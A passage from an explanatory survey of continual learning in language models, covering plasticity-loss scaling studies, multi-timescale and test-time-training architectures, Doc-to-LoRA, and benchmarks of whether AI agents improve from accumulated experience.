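These networks were small and learned from pictures or a simulator. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, June 2026), from the AI company Zyphra, reports a similar test on transformers that predict text. The researchers trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the embeddings, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then went through the languages again with new text.

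At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. Vietnamese was therefore always new to the model. At first, experience with other languages helped most models to learn it faster. Later this trend reversed in every model. The reversal came after 6 blocks of 5 billion tokens in the smallest model and after 118 in the largest. The fitted curve was

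T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where T is the number of blocks before the reversal and P the number of weights. Since the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of only about 1.8.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that their three smallest models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese even when trained on all eight languages mixed together. This is evidence against the suggestion, made by some researchers, that loss of plasticity is an artefact of abrupt switches between tasks. Mixing the languages did slow the decline in at least one model, which had 27 million weights and fell below its initial performance after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

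### What the exponent implies

Suppose the onset comes after cN^b tokens, where N is the number of weights, and that developers train each model on kN tokens. Training length divided by onset is then

kN / cN^b = (k/c) N^(1−b)

If b is below 1, this ratio grows with N and eventually passes 1, so a large enough model reaches the onset during training. The size required depends heavily on b and k. The values of b used below are assumptions, chosen to cover roughly the measured exponent's margin of error, and c comes from the onset in the model with 314 million weights.

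| Assumed b | Size at which training reaches the onset, with 1,000 tokens per weight | With 20 tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.5 billion weights | 10¹⁵ weights |
| 0.8 | 7 billion weights | 2 × 10¹⁸ weights |
| 0.9 | 170 billion weights | 2 × 10²⁸ weights |

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, nobody will ever build a model large enough to reach the onset. But developers who want cheap models train small ones for much longer. Marek and colleagues mention ratios of up to 60,000 tokens per weight, which is well past the onset for every model in the Zyphra study. So scale helps in practice, provided developers don't increase the training data too much along with it.

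Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found something similar with a different test. They first trained small image networks on random labels, which left the narrow ones permanently worse at a later task but almost didn't affect the wide ones. They then trained language models with 100 million to a billion weights, using more data for the larger models. At every size, models that spent the first half of training on other data, such as code or German, ended up worse at English than models that started with English. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models that started with English also saw about twice as much of it.

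Extrapolating the Zyphra curve is risky. The curve is based on eight models, only one of which has more than 106 million weights, and a trillion-weight model would be about 3,000 times as large as the largest of them. The exponent is also only 1.7 standard errors below 1, so the data don't rule out an onset that grows in proportion to size, in which case larger models would never reach it.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare their curve with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which found that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after training on more than 2 trillion tokens. The curve predicts that this starts at 1.8 trillion, which is close. For models with 7 billion weights, it predicts 9 trillion. The 2025 study found no consistent harm in such models after 2 trillion, but this is weak evidence for the curve, since many other curves would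 also put the onset beyond 2 trillion.

The onset is also only the point at which further training stops helping, and the decline after it was gradual. The employee in the earlier example processed 10 million tokens a year, which is negligible compared with 9 trillion. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that updated its weights after every message would make far more updates per token than these models did, and the simulated robot failed much sooner.

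### Architecture or learning procedure?

Most of this evidence points to the learning procedure rather than the architecture. Dohare and colleagues restored plasticity in the same networks that had lost it, and say the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning". Javed likewise calls the gap algorithmic. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changed only the pretraining optimiser, and the resulting models forgot less when they learned new material, though they were no better at predicting the pretraining text. *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision* (2022) found no clear evidence that convolutional networks forget more than transformers.

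These remedies are less certain to work for large language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found dormant units, growing weights and nearly useless attention heads, but none of these tracked the loss of plasticity in every model. They trained with a standard penalty on large weights, and it didn't prevent the decline. A stronger penalty might prevent it. They cite *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) as showing that a stronger penalty can help models adapt, even though it makes them worse at predicting their pretraining text. Nobody seems to have tried continual backpropagation on their multilingual test, which would be a natural next experiment.

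Architecture still matters. Normalisation helped old facts return in experiments by Palit and colleagues. Some studies of size found that wide networks forget less than deep ones with the same number of weights. New designs such as Nested Learning let different parts of a network change at different speeds.

The firmest architectural limit is the number of weights, because a network of fixed size can't store an unlimited amount. For text, this limit may be fairly distant. At the loss of 1.97 predicted earlier for Chinchilla, each token carries about 2.8 bits that the model couldn't have predicted, so remembering a year of the employee's work (10 million tokens) word for word would take about 28 million bits. Marek and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 to 28 billion bits. If pretraining left 1% of that free, the model could store five to ten years of the work,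 as long as its learning procedure could add it without disturbing what the model already stores.

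## Do architectures designed for continual learning do better on equal terms?

If the transformer's architecture prevents continual learning, a network designed for continual learning should beat a transformer with the same number of weights, given the same data and computing power. Researchers have recently built several such designs. Some change the layers, while others keep the transformer and change only how its weights learn. If the second kind succeeds, the transformer's architecture wasn't the limit. Nearly all the results so far come from the teams that built the designs.

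### Layers that learn at different speeds

Hope, Google Research's model from *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), changes the layers the most. The paper compares a deployed transformer to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but can't form new long-term memories. The transformer's stored keys and values change with every token, its weights never change, and no part of it updates at a rate in between.

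Hope adds parts that change at intermediate rates. Where a transformer layer has one small network after its attention step, Hope has a chain of them:

y = M_k( … M₂(M₁(x)) … )

Here x is the current token. Block M_ℓ keeps its weights fixed for C_ℓ tokens, then takes one training step on all of them. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* describes a version with four levels, whose update intervals range from 16 tokens to 16 million. If an employee learned this way and processed 10 million tokens a year, her fastest block would update 625,000 times in the first year, and her slowest would first update more than halfway through the second. The fast blocks learn new material quickly but soon overwrite it, while the slow ones are meant to retain lasting knowledge. The full version of Hope also replaces attention with a memory network, based on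 Google's earlier Titans design, that updates its own weights as it reads.

According to The Decoder, Hope averaged about 58 on standard benchmarks with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, compared with 57 for Titans and 52 for a transformer. Titans therefore already had most of Hope's lead over the transformer. Hope also does extra gradient calculations as it reads, so the models were matched on size and data but not on computation.

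Those benchmarks test ordinary language modelling. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* summarises a more relevant experiment, which is probably the best evidence for Hope. The Google team took Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, kept its attention, replaced the small networks with multi-speed chains, and trained it on 15 billion more tokens. The model then had to learn to translate two languages it had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model learning in context forgot the first language when it was given the second. A version of Hope with three levels did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone.

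A more widely quoted result comes from BABILong, where a model has to combine facts scattered through a very long text. Hope stayed above 90% accuracy at 10 million tokens, while GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. This result is less informative because the researchers had fine-tuned Hope for the task but not GPT-4. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, thinks that Google's results don't solve forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it.

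It is also unclear how much of Hope's success is due to its architecture. Here we count the chain of blocks as architecture and the update schedule as part of the learning procedure. Behrouz and colleagues would object to this division, because they regard architectures and optimisers as the same kind of thing at different levels. But running the same chain with its updates switched off would show how much each contributes.

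### Weights that train while the model reads

Tandon and colleagues did run that experiment on their own design, end-to-end test-time training. The full version is a transformer whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one training step on its own prediction errors, so the weights keep a compressed record of text outside the attention window. Only the last quarter of the layers change, and each of these also has a second small network that stays fixed to protect knowledge from pretraining.

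As in the toy version without attention described earlier, training has to prepare the starting weights W₀ for these updates. Ordinary training lowers the average loss of W₀ itself. Tandon and colleagues instead minimise

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where ℓₜ is the loss on token t and Wₜ₋₁ is what the weights have become by then through the model's own updates. (This is the simplest version, with an update after every token.) Since those updates are themselves gradient steps, the optimiser has to compute gradients of gradients.

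They compared this design with six others, including a transformer with full attention, at 3 billion weights and 164 billion tokens. They made some of the model's networks narrower so that the second set didn't increase its total size. The design predicted text better than full attention did throughout documents of up to 128,000 tokens, and processed the longest ones 2.7 times as fast. Its advantage in prediction shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights, then stayed roughly steady.

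In models with 760 million weights, an ordinary transformer had a loss of 2.827. The modified network had a loss of 2.825 with its updates switched off and 2.805 with them on. Nearly all the reduction therefore came from the learning procedure, and Tandon and colleagues conclude that architecture plays only a "minor, supporting role".

However, the training time wasn't equal. On sequences of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pretraining, test-time training took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training. If developers spent that time training the ordinary transformer on 3.4 times as much text, the scaling law given earlier suggests that its loss would fall by more than 0.1, several times the gain from test-time training. That law comes from different data, and better software could make the new method faster. But at present, the ordinary transformer would probably do better at this length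 if both had the same training time.

Architecture did matter for exact recall. When Tandon and colleagues hid a password in 128,000 tokens of other text, the transformer with full attention found it 99% of the time. Their own model found it 6% of the time, and the recurrent designs did about as badly. Compressing text discards details that seem irrelevant, just as summarising it does. Their model returns to its starting weights for each new document, so these experiments don't show whether it can accumulate knowledge over many documents.

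The same study provides something close to an outside test of Hope. One of the six alternatives was TTT-KVB, and Tandon and colleagues say that Titans and Nested Learning follow a similar construction. At 760 million weights, TTT-KVB's loss was 2.818, only 0.009 better than the transformer's, and at 3 billion weights it did worse relative to the transformer as documents grew longer. The Decoder reports perplexities of about 13 for Hope and 20 for the transformer, which correspond to a difference in loss of about 0.4. Different test data may explain part of the gap between 0.009 and 0.4, and TTT-KVB isn't Hope, but the gap is still a reason to test Hope itself independently.

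### A phase of offline training

Google's sleep framework extends Hope. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, have the model stop taking input whenever one of its faster blocks is about to update and lose its old contents. It then goes through three steps:

1. It computes the fast block's new weights without applying them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, called an expert, to the next slower block. A copy of the model with both changes learns to reproduce the answers of the model as it was before, using text that the models write themselves. Only the new expert changes during this training.
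3. It applies the fast block's update and clears out that block's temporary experts, making room for new ones.

The slower block's old weights don't change, which prevents the kind of interference seen in the earlier example, where two tasks shared one weight.

A second stage, called dreaming, builds on an earlier method, SEAL. The model writes practice material about something it has read, and a copy of the model trains on each piece. The model earns a reward if the copy then does better on a test. While writing, the model also activates randomly chosen experts, which is meant to connect unrelated knowledge.

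In one experiment, models studied 200 passages and then answered questions without seeing them.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model that never saw the passages | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with two memory levels | 44.3% |
| Sleep, with four memory levels | 46.2% |
| The four-level version without dreaming | 36.2% |

Dreaming, which is part of the learning procedure, contributed 10 points, while going from two memory levels to four contributed about 2.

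Growing the network by adding experts seems to have made little difference in the maths tests. With sleep training, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights rose from 73.8% to 79.2% on the 2024 AIME exam, and it reached 78.2% without the added experts. That one-point difference is about a third of a question on the 30-question exam, although the scores average 16 attempts. On a set of eight visual puzzles, sleep training scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%, a gap of less than one puzzle.

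The results for the multi-speed blocks are also hard to reconcile. Behrouz and colleagues found that updating the slowest block more often worsened performance on long texts, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that doing so helped in the original Hope experiments.

Whether the added experts count as a new architecture is debatable. Behrouz and colleagues suggest including the extra weights from the start and keeping them inactive until a sleep phase needs them. Google's announcement describes the method as working within a fixed architecture, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. On that description, the network starts out larger than it needs to be, and the learning procedure controls when it uses the spare capacity.

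### Writing a document into the weights

Doc-to-LoRA, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, leaves the language model frozen and trains a second network to write changes to its weights. It is a faster form of context distillation, which trains a model to answer questions as if a document were still in front of it. For a document c, questions x and answers y, context distillation minimises

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

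where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the changed ones. The original model sees the document and the changed one doesn't. This works fairly well but requires a separate training run for every document.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a network with 309 million weights to produce the result of such a run directly. It takes the model's internal activations as the model reads the document, and outputs two thin matrices A and B for each layer it changes:

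W′ = W + αBA

where W is one of the layer's weight matrices and α a scaling factor. If W has 10,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and A and B have a rank (their shorter side) of 8, the change takes 96,000 numbers instead of 20 million.

The main tests used Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. On questions about short passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score the same model got with the passage in its context, and it absorbed each passage in less than a second. On a sample of 100 passages, it reached 87%, while context distillation with 100 practice questions per passage reached 65% and took more than ten minutes per passage. The comparison favors Doc-to-LoRA because its second network had already trained on millions of examples. Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation with hundreds or thousands of questions to overtake Doc-to-LoRA.

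In a simpler test, the second network trained on texts of at most 256 tokens and could then store a number hidden in a text of about 40,000 tokens, five times as many as Gemma 2 can read at once. It did this by splitting the text into chunks and adding a separate pair of thin matrices for each chunk.

That approach would be difficult to continue for years. In the main experiments, each chunk of 8,000 tokens adds 8 to the rank. The employee's 10 million tokens a year would make 1,250 chunks and a total rank of 10,000, but a matrix with 2,000 columns can't have a rank above 2,000. The system would need some way to merge or discard old changes. The second network is also frozen after training, so the rule for changing the weights stays fixed.

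### How equal the terms were

| Design | Largest model | Main comparison | Equal terms? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope, trained from scratch | 1.3 billion weights | Transformer and Titans, on language benchmarks | Same size and data, but more computing per token | About 58, against 52 and 57 |
| Hope, converted from Llama 3 | 8 billion | Learning two languages in context | Same starting model, but more computing in use | Little forgetting of either language |
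| Sleep framework | 8 billion | Fine-tuning and SEAL, on recall of facts | Same starting models, but extra weights and no stated match in computing | 46.2%, against 32.0% and 43.2% |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | Full-attention transformer and five other designs, on predicting long texts | Same size and data, but up to 3.4 times slower to train | Better prediction, much worse exact recall |
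| Doc-to-LoRA | 7 billion (main results at 2 billion) | Reading the document, and context distillation | No, because it has a second network with its own training | 82.5% of the score from reading, in under a second |

None of these comparisons shows a new architecture doing better with size, data and computing all equal. The comparison that comes closest is test-time training, where the layers made almost no difference until the weights began to change. Doc-to-LoRA and the converted Llama also keep the transformer's attention, so their success is further evidence that a transformer can be part of a system that keeps learning.

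The tests are also rather far from what Sutton has in mind. The models learned from documents, translations and labelled examples that someone gave them. Dreaming is a partial exception, because the model is rewarded for the effects of its own writing, but that writing affects a copy of itself, not the world.

A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* thinks the main bottleneck is data. He argues that Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, but researchers wouldn't know because they train it on books and PDFs, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. Researchers could collect records of people learning, reward models for learning, or build an architecture that tends to learn even without such examples. If he is right, architecture could make up for missing data, much as convolutional networks needed fewer photographs than transformers.

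### Must the architecture change when the data drift?

Hahn and Raghavan (2026), in *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning*, make a more general claim. They argue that when data keep drifting, changing the weights alone isn't enough to prevent forgetting, and the architecture has to change as well. The learner's goal in their framework is to keep the total loss on all tasks so far as low as possible:

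Σᵢ ℓ( f(w, ψ), Xᵢ )

Here w stands for the weights, ψ for the architecture and Xᵢ for the data of task i. For each task, some region of possible weights gives acceptable results. The network's weights must lie in all of these regions, and the overlap between them shrinks as tasks become more numerous and varied. Changing the architecture can enlarge the overlap. The earlier two-task network, which needed its second weight, is a small example.

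The argument builds on a theorem from earlier work by Chakraborty and Raghavan, which has four main conditions:

- The network makes a fixed number of weight updates for each task.
- Every new task brings further change.
- The loss is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in its inputs can't cause an arbitrarily large jump.
- The learning rate is small.

Under these conditions, the network gets worse and worse at representing its tasks as their number grows.

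The last two conditions seem mostly harmless for language models. The first is a choice, since a developer can train for longer on harder material. The second is the most doubtful, because new text shares its grammar, arithmetic and most of its facts with old text. If new tasks increasingly resemble old ones, the overlap need not disappear. The goal is also stricter than continual learning usually requires, because it counts every past task equally forever, including those nobody needs any more.

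Hahn and Raghavan say their analysis covers language models because their definition of a neural network is general enough to include them. But their framework treats inputs as points in a continuous space, whereas text consists of separate tokens, and their experiments used feedforward, convolutional and graph networks. They report up to 100-fold improvements over networks with a fixed architecture. Since their method can add neurons, a fair comparison would start the fixed network with as many neurons as the growing one ends up with.

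For language models, the theorem therefore supports little more than the point that a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. Hahn and Raghavan test one architectural change, which is changing the number of neurons. Adding neurons is close to what advocates of scaling already recommend, except that the network grows during use.

### Starting from scratch or from an existing model

The toy version of test-time training gives some support to Javed's view that Oak Lab must train a new model from scratch, because updating the weights made a big difference only when earlier training had prepared them for it.

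Later results suggest that preparation doesn't have to start from random weights. Converting Llama 3 took 15 billion tokens, about 1% of what Chinchilla trained on. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes an addition to existing models that updates some of their weights as they process text. The training target is the model's own representation of the next token. This raised scores on questions about long documents by 5.6 points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 3.7 points for a Mistral model with 7 billion, without harming their general knowledge. Tandon and colleagues expect that their method could start from an ordinary pretrained transformer, but left this for future work.

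So small additions seem to be enough for learning within a document, or from a few tasks in a row. Javed's claim is about systems that learn for years, and none of these experiments lasted nearly that long. The loss of plasticity in the multilingual experiments is a reason to take his claim seriously, but it appeared only after billions of tokens, and the remedy might be a better way of updating existing models.

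Even a successful conversion would have practical drawbacks. Companies can serve many people cheaply because everyone shares the same weights, and they would lose much of that saving if the model learned separately for each user. Goodhart adds that people trust current models partly because they behave the same way from one day to the next.

Some people at the large AI companies expect continual learning to be easier than it looks. The publication *Transformer* quotes Dario Amodei saying there is some evidence for this, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as largely static.

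## Do today's AI agents get better with experience?

An agent built on a frozen model can still improve through use if the software around the model records what happened. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this software, which supplies the model's memory, tools and instructions, the harness. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, they count the agent's improvement as continual learning if it persists. Sampling ten answers to a question and picking the best may improve that answer, but it usually leaves the system no better at the next question.

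Most benchmarks can't detect improvement from experience because they treat every task as a fresh start. A high score shows that a model can do the tasks, but not that earlier tasks helped it do later ones better. The ability may come entirely from training. Tests of memory often have a similar gap. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many of them consist of questions about a ready-made history, such as an old chat log. An agent can pass by looking up the answers, without having learned to do anything new.

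### Measuring the improvement

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each agent through a sequence of tasks twice. (Their benchmark is unrelated to CL-bench, the test of invented knowledge described earlier.) In one run the agent keeps whatever it has accumulated, and in the other they reset it after every task. The gain on task t is

gₜ = rₜ(memory kept) − rₜ(reset)

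where r is the reward. Suppose two agents each do five tasks, with a maximum reward of 1 per task.

| Task | Static agent, memory kept | Static agent, reset | Improving agent, memory kept | Improving agent, reset | Improving agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
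| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Anyone who needs these five tasks done should choose the static agent, but it has learned nothing. The improving agent's reward falls on the third task, which is harder, while its gain keeps rising. To compare results across different kinds of task, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

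normalised gain = (average with memory kept − average when reset) / (maximum − average when reset)

This is 0 for the static agent and 0.2/0.7, or 29%, for the improving one.

Because of the division, an agent that goes from 0.90 to 0.95 gets the same normalised gain, 50%, as one that goes from 0 to 0.5. The measure also doesn't distinguish acquiring a skill from remembering facts. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent receives 90 radio scans and must report every part of the band that transmitters use, including transmitters that are currently silent. It could gain a good deal just by keeping a list of the parts it has already seen in use.

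Each task must include something to learn that isn't in the model's training data. Stringing together existing exam questions wouldn't work, because solving one usually doesn't help with the next. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under deliberately obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it doesn't use, so using 12 queries earns 0.2 and using 3 earns 0.8. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

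### What the agents gained

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including forecasting sales and playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits. The models came out between December 2025 and April 2026.

| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Normalised gain (with 95% margin) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
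| Claude Code, which condenses old context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Whole history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| ACE, a playbook revised after each task | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
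| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |
| Whole history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $8 |
| Whole history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

All of these agents got better with experience, though the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepad and ACE, but it tied with Mem0 on gain. How much an agent improved wasn't closely tied to its general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than cheaper models from the same families, although the margins of error overlap for the two Claude models.

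The averages hide large differences between tasks. The top-ranked agent learned quickly in sales forecasting and steadily in the radio task, but gained almost nothing in poker, programming or epidemiology. In the database task, much of its gain arose because the reset version often scored zero.

In a talk about the benchmark, *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), Asawa described two typical failures. A model forecasting sales learned that its first forecast was too high and lowered the next one too far. A person would then try something in between, but the model went back to its first forecast. In the epidemiology task, a model with a notepad dismissed relevant notes on the grounds that they came from a different study and didn't apply.

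Asawa's group also divided each gain into what came from the first task after a change in the environment, when only older knowledge can help, and what came from later tasks, once the agent has had some feedback on the new situation. GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context gained almost nothing on those first tasks, so it adapted to each situation but carried little over to the next.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls how much earlier tasks can help with later ones. In its compositional sequences, earlier tasks supply pieces that later tasks need. For example, an agent might write a function that checks dates and later need it for a booking program. In its naive sequences, nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful. The paper compares several memory designs on coding, research and language reasoning tasks, including a new design that stores past interactions,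 insights and skills and filters out unreliable ones.

Compositional sequences showed more clearly which designs helped agents learn. In naive sequences and on held-out tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. A lack of improvement can therefore mean that the sequence contained little worth learning. But in most jobs, yesterday's work isn't guaranteed to be useful today, so a memory that does harm when it isn't needed is a practical problem.

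*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) explains that more experience can fail to help an agent because old and new memories compete for limited space in the context. Storing experience outside the weights prevents new learning from overwriting it, but the agent can still in effect forget a memory by failing to retrieve it when needed.

*AhaBench* (2026) tests whether experience produces insights that an agent can reuse. In one setting, a model sees solved puzzles, then asks questions to uncover a new hidden story. The solved puzzles helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, whose score rose by 12.57 points. Every model also improved when given hints, but lost much of that improvement once the hints were removed, mostly because it no longer explained the hidden story completely.

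### Do agents use the lessons they write down?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered agents' memories to find out what the agents relied on. They studied four systems that keep the model frozen and store its experience. Some of this experience is kept as raw, step-by-step records of earlier successful attempts, and the rest is condensed into short lessons, such as a rule of thumb for searching a website.

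If an agent uses a memory, ruining it should change what the agent does. So the researchers blanked out the raw records, shuffled their steps or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks. They altered the lessons in similar ways, and also garbled key details or replaced the whole text with symbols such as "%$#&".

Ruining the raw records lowered scores substantially on most tasks, but ruining the lessons usually made little or no difference, even when only symbols were left. The pattern held for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights and for stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models scored higher overall and presumably wrote better lessons, but their scores still depended much less on the lessons than on the records.

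One possible explanation is that the raw records made the lessons redundant. To check this, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds* (2026), an unsigned explainer, reports that ReasoningBank beat an agent without memory by 8.3 percentage points on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of WebArena task that Zhao's group tried, but garbled, irrelevant or meaningless lessons worked nearly as well as the real ones, and occasionally better. The researchers suggest that the agent may be responding to something superficial, such as the presence of a block of text in the expected place.

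Researchers who compare an agent with and without its memory would count such an effect as learning. A better control would replace the memory with meaningless text of the same form. The effect might explain some of the gains in Continual Learning Bench, but it can't explain all of them, since an agent couldn't learn from meaningless text which prices are in cents.

Zhao and colleagues offer three reasons why agents neglect lessons:

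- Many lessons are vague or don't fit the current task. When Qwen3-32B failed at a shopping task that it had solved without lessons, the cause in 79% of cases was that a lesson had distracted it from the goal.
- The model gives lessons little weight. The researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output, and found that the lessons' influence was low throughout the network, while the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers.
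- Some tasks don't require experience. On 100 questions that combine several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 with various parts of it ruined, presumably because it already knew enough.

A frozen model may still be able to learn from notes. A capable model gains nothing from a lesson like "check the page carefully before you click", so garbling it does no harm, but garbling a note about how a particular database stores prices probably would. Zhao and colleagues recommend task-specific lessons that the agent retrieves only when it needs them.

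But the result is discouraging for long use, because the raw records that agents use best also take up the most room. At the 10 million tokens a year estimated earlier, an employee's raw history would soon outgrow any current context window, and a frozen model would have to work mainly from condensed notes. On Continual Learning Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained more with its whole history (25%) than with a notepad (18%). Notes that a model writes about itself can also be wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that an agent may later retrieve its own reflections as though they were facts, which resembles the earlier problem of a model treating its own guess as an expert's choice.

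### Working out an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, the best frontier model at the benchmark's release in March, scored 0.50%. The foundation then measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

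The September figure, 62.7%, is the fair one to compare with other models because it comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't depend on which company made the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

The later scores come from new models with different training, so the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% doesn't itself show any agent improving with experience. But the ability those models acquired is largely an ability to learn. Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so whatever it discovers about the controls has to stay in its context or in notes. It acts, observes the result and plays better because of it, which is learning from experience as defined at the start. The theory of in-context learning allowed for this, but most earlier demonstrations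 used toy problems such as coins and grids.

How far this ability extends is less clear. A model trained on thousands of similar games might only need to identify which familiar kind it is playing, just as the network trained on two kinds of coin only had to decide between them. People also draw on their experience of other games, so some reliance on familiar games is legitimate. Testing the model on games whose rules differ in kind from anything in its training would help, but outsiders usually don't know what the training included.

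Both harnesses used the same model, but changing how the system managed its context raised the score by 37 points. Most of Astra's failures on the Standard harness therefore can't have come from limits on what its network could compute. This seems to conflict with Continual Learning Bench, where elaborate memory systems rarely beat the simplest one. Perhaps OpenAI trained Astra to work with these particular features, whereas the notepad and ACE were added to finished models. The tasks also differ a lot, so the results may not conflict.

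Success within a game is also weak evidence of how an agent will do when the situation changes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that stores everything it knows in a folder of scripts and notes, so researchers can read exactly what it has kept. When the task changed, agents built on different models all kept old and new knowledge separate and didn't try to reconcile them. They carried over rules they had learned but threw away the scripts that had established those rules. Outdated notes sometimes made an agent play worse, although the researchers found a way to fix this.

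Someone who starts a new job goes through many such changes in six months and may wait weeks to learn whether a decision was right, whereas a game gives feedback after every move. Continual Learning Bench is closer to a job, but its sequences contain only tens of tasks, and Asawa concedes that longer ones might strain a method that keeps everything in context. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, in which each task is a small machine-learning research project. The agent forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget. The test measures whether what the agent kept from earlier projects changes where it starts, what it explores and how well it performs. This would still fall far short of testing months of continuous use.

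### Products whose weights change with use

A few products do update their weights from use. The best-known example is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit in Cursor's code editor and which Javed counted as a continual learner. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on how users respond to its suggestions. According to *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds*, turning a model's suggestions into fresh training data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor has also updated Composer, its coding agent, from real use as often as every five hours.

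A simple example shows how users' responses can train such a model. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 1, a rejected one earns −0.5, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of

p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

which is positive only when p is above one third. The model therefore learns both what to suggest and when to stay silent. Nobody has to write out the right answers, and the data come from the model's own behaviour in the world, which Sutton considers essential.

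This is real learning from experience, and it continues after release. But the conditions are unusually favourable, because the user responds within seconds, the model makes a vast number of suggestions, and a bad one does little harm. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a programmer can accept code that later turns out to be wrong. And the updates pool everyone's data, so they don't tailor the model to one programmer, a limitation Javed complained about.

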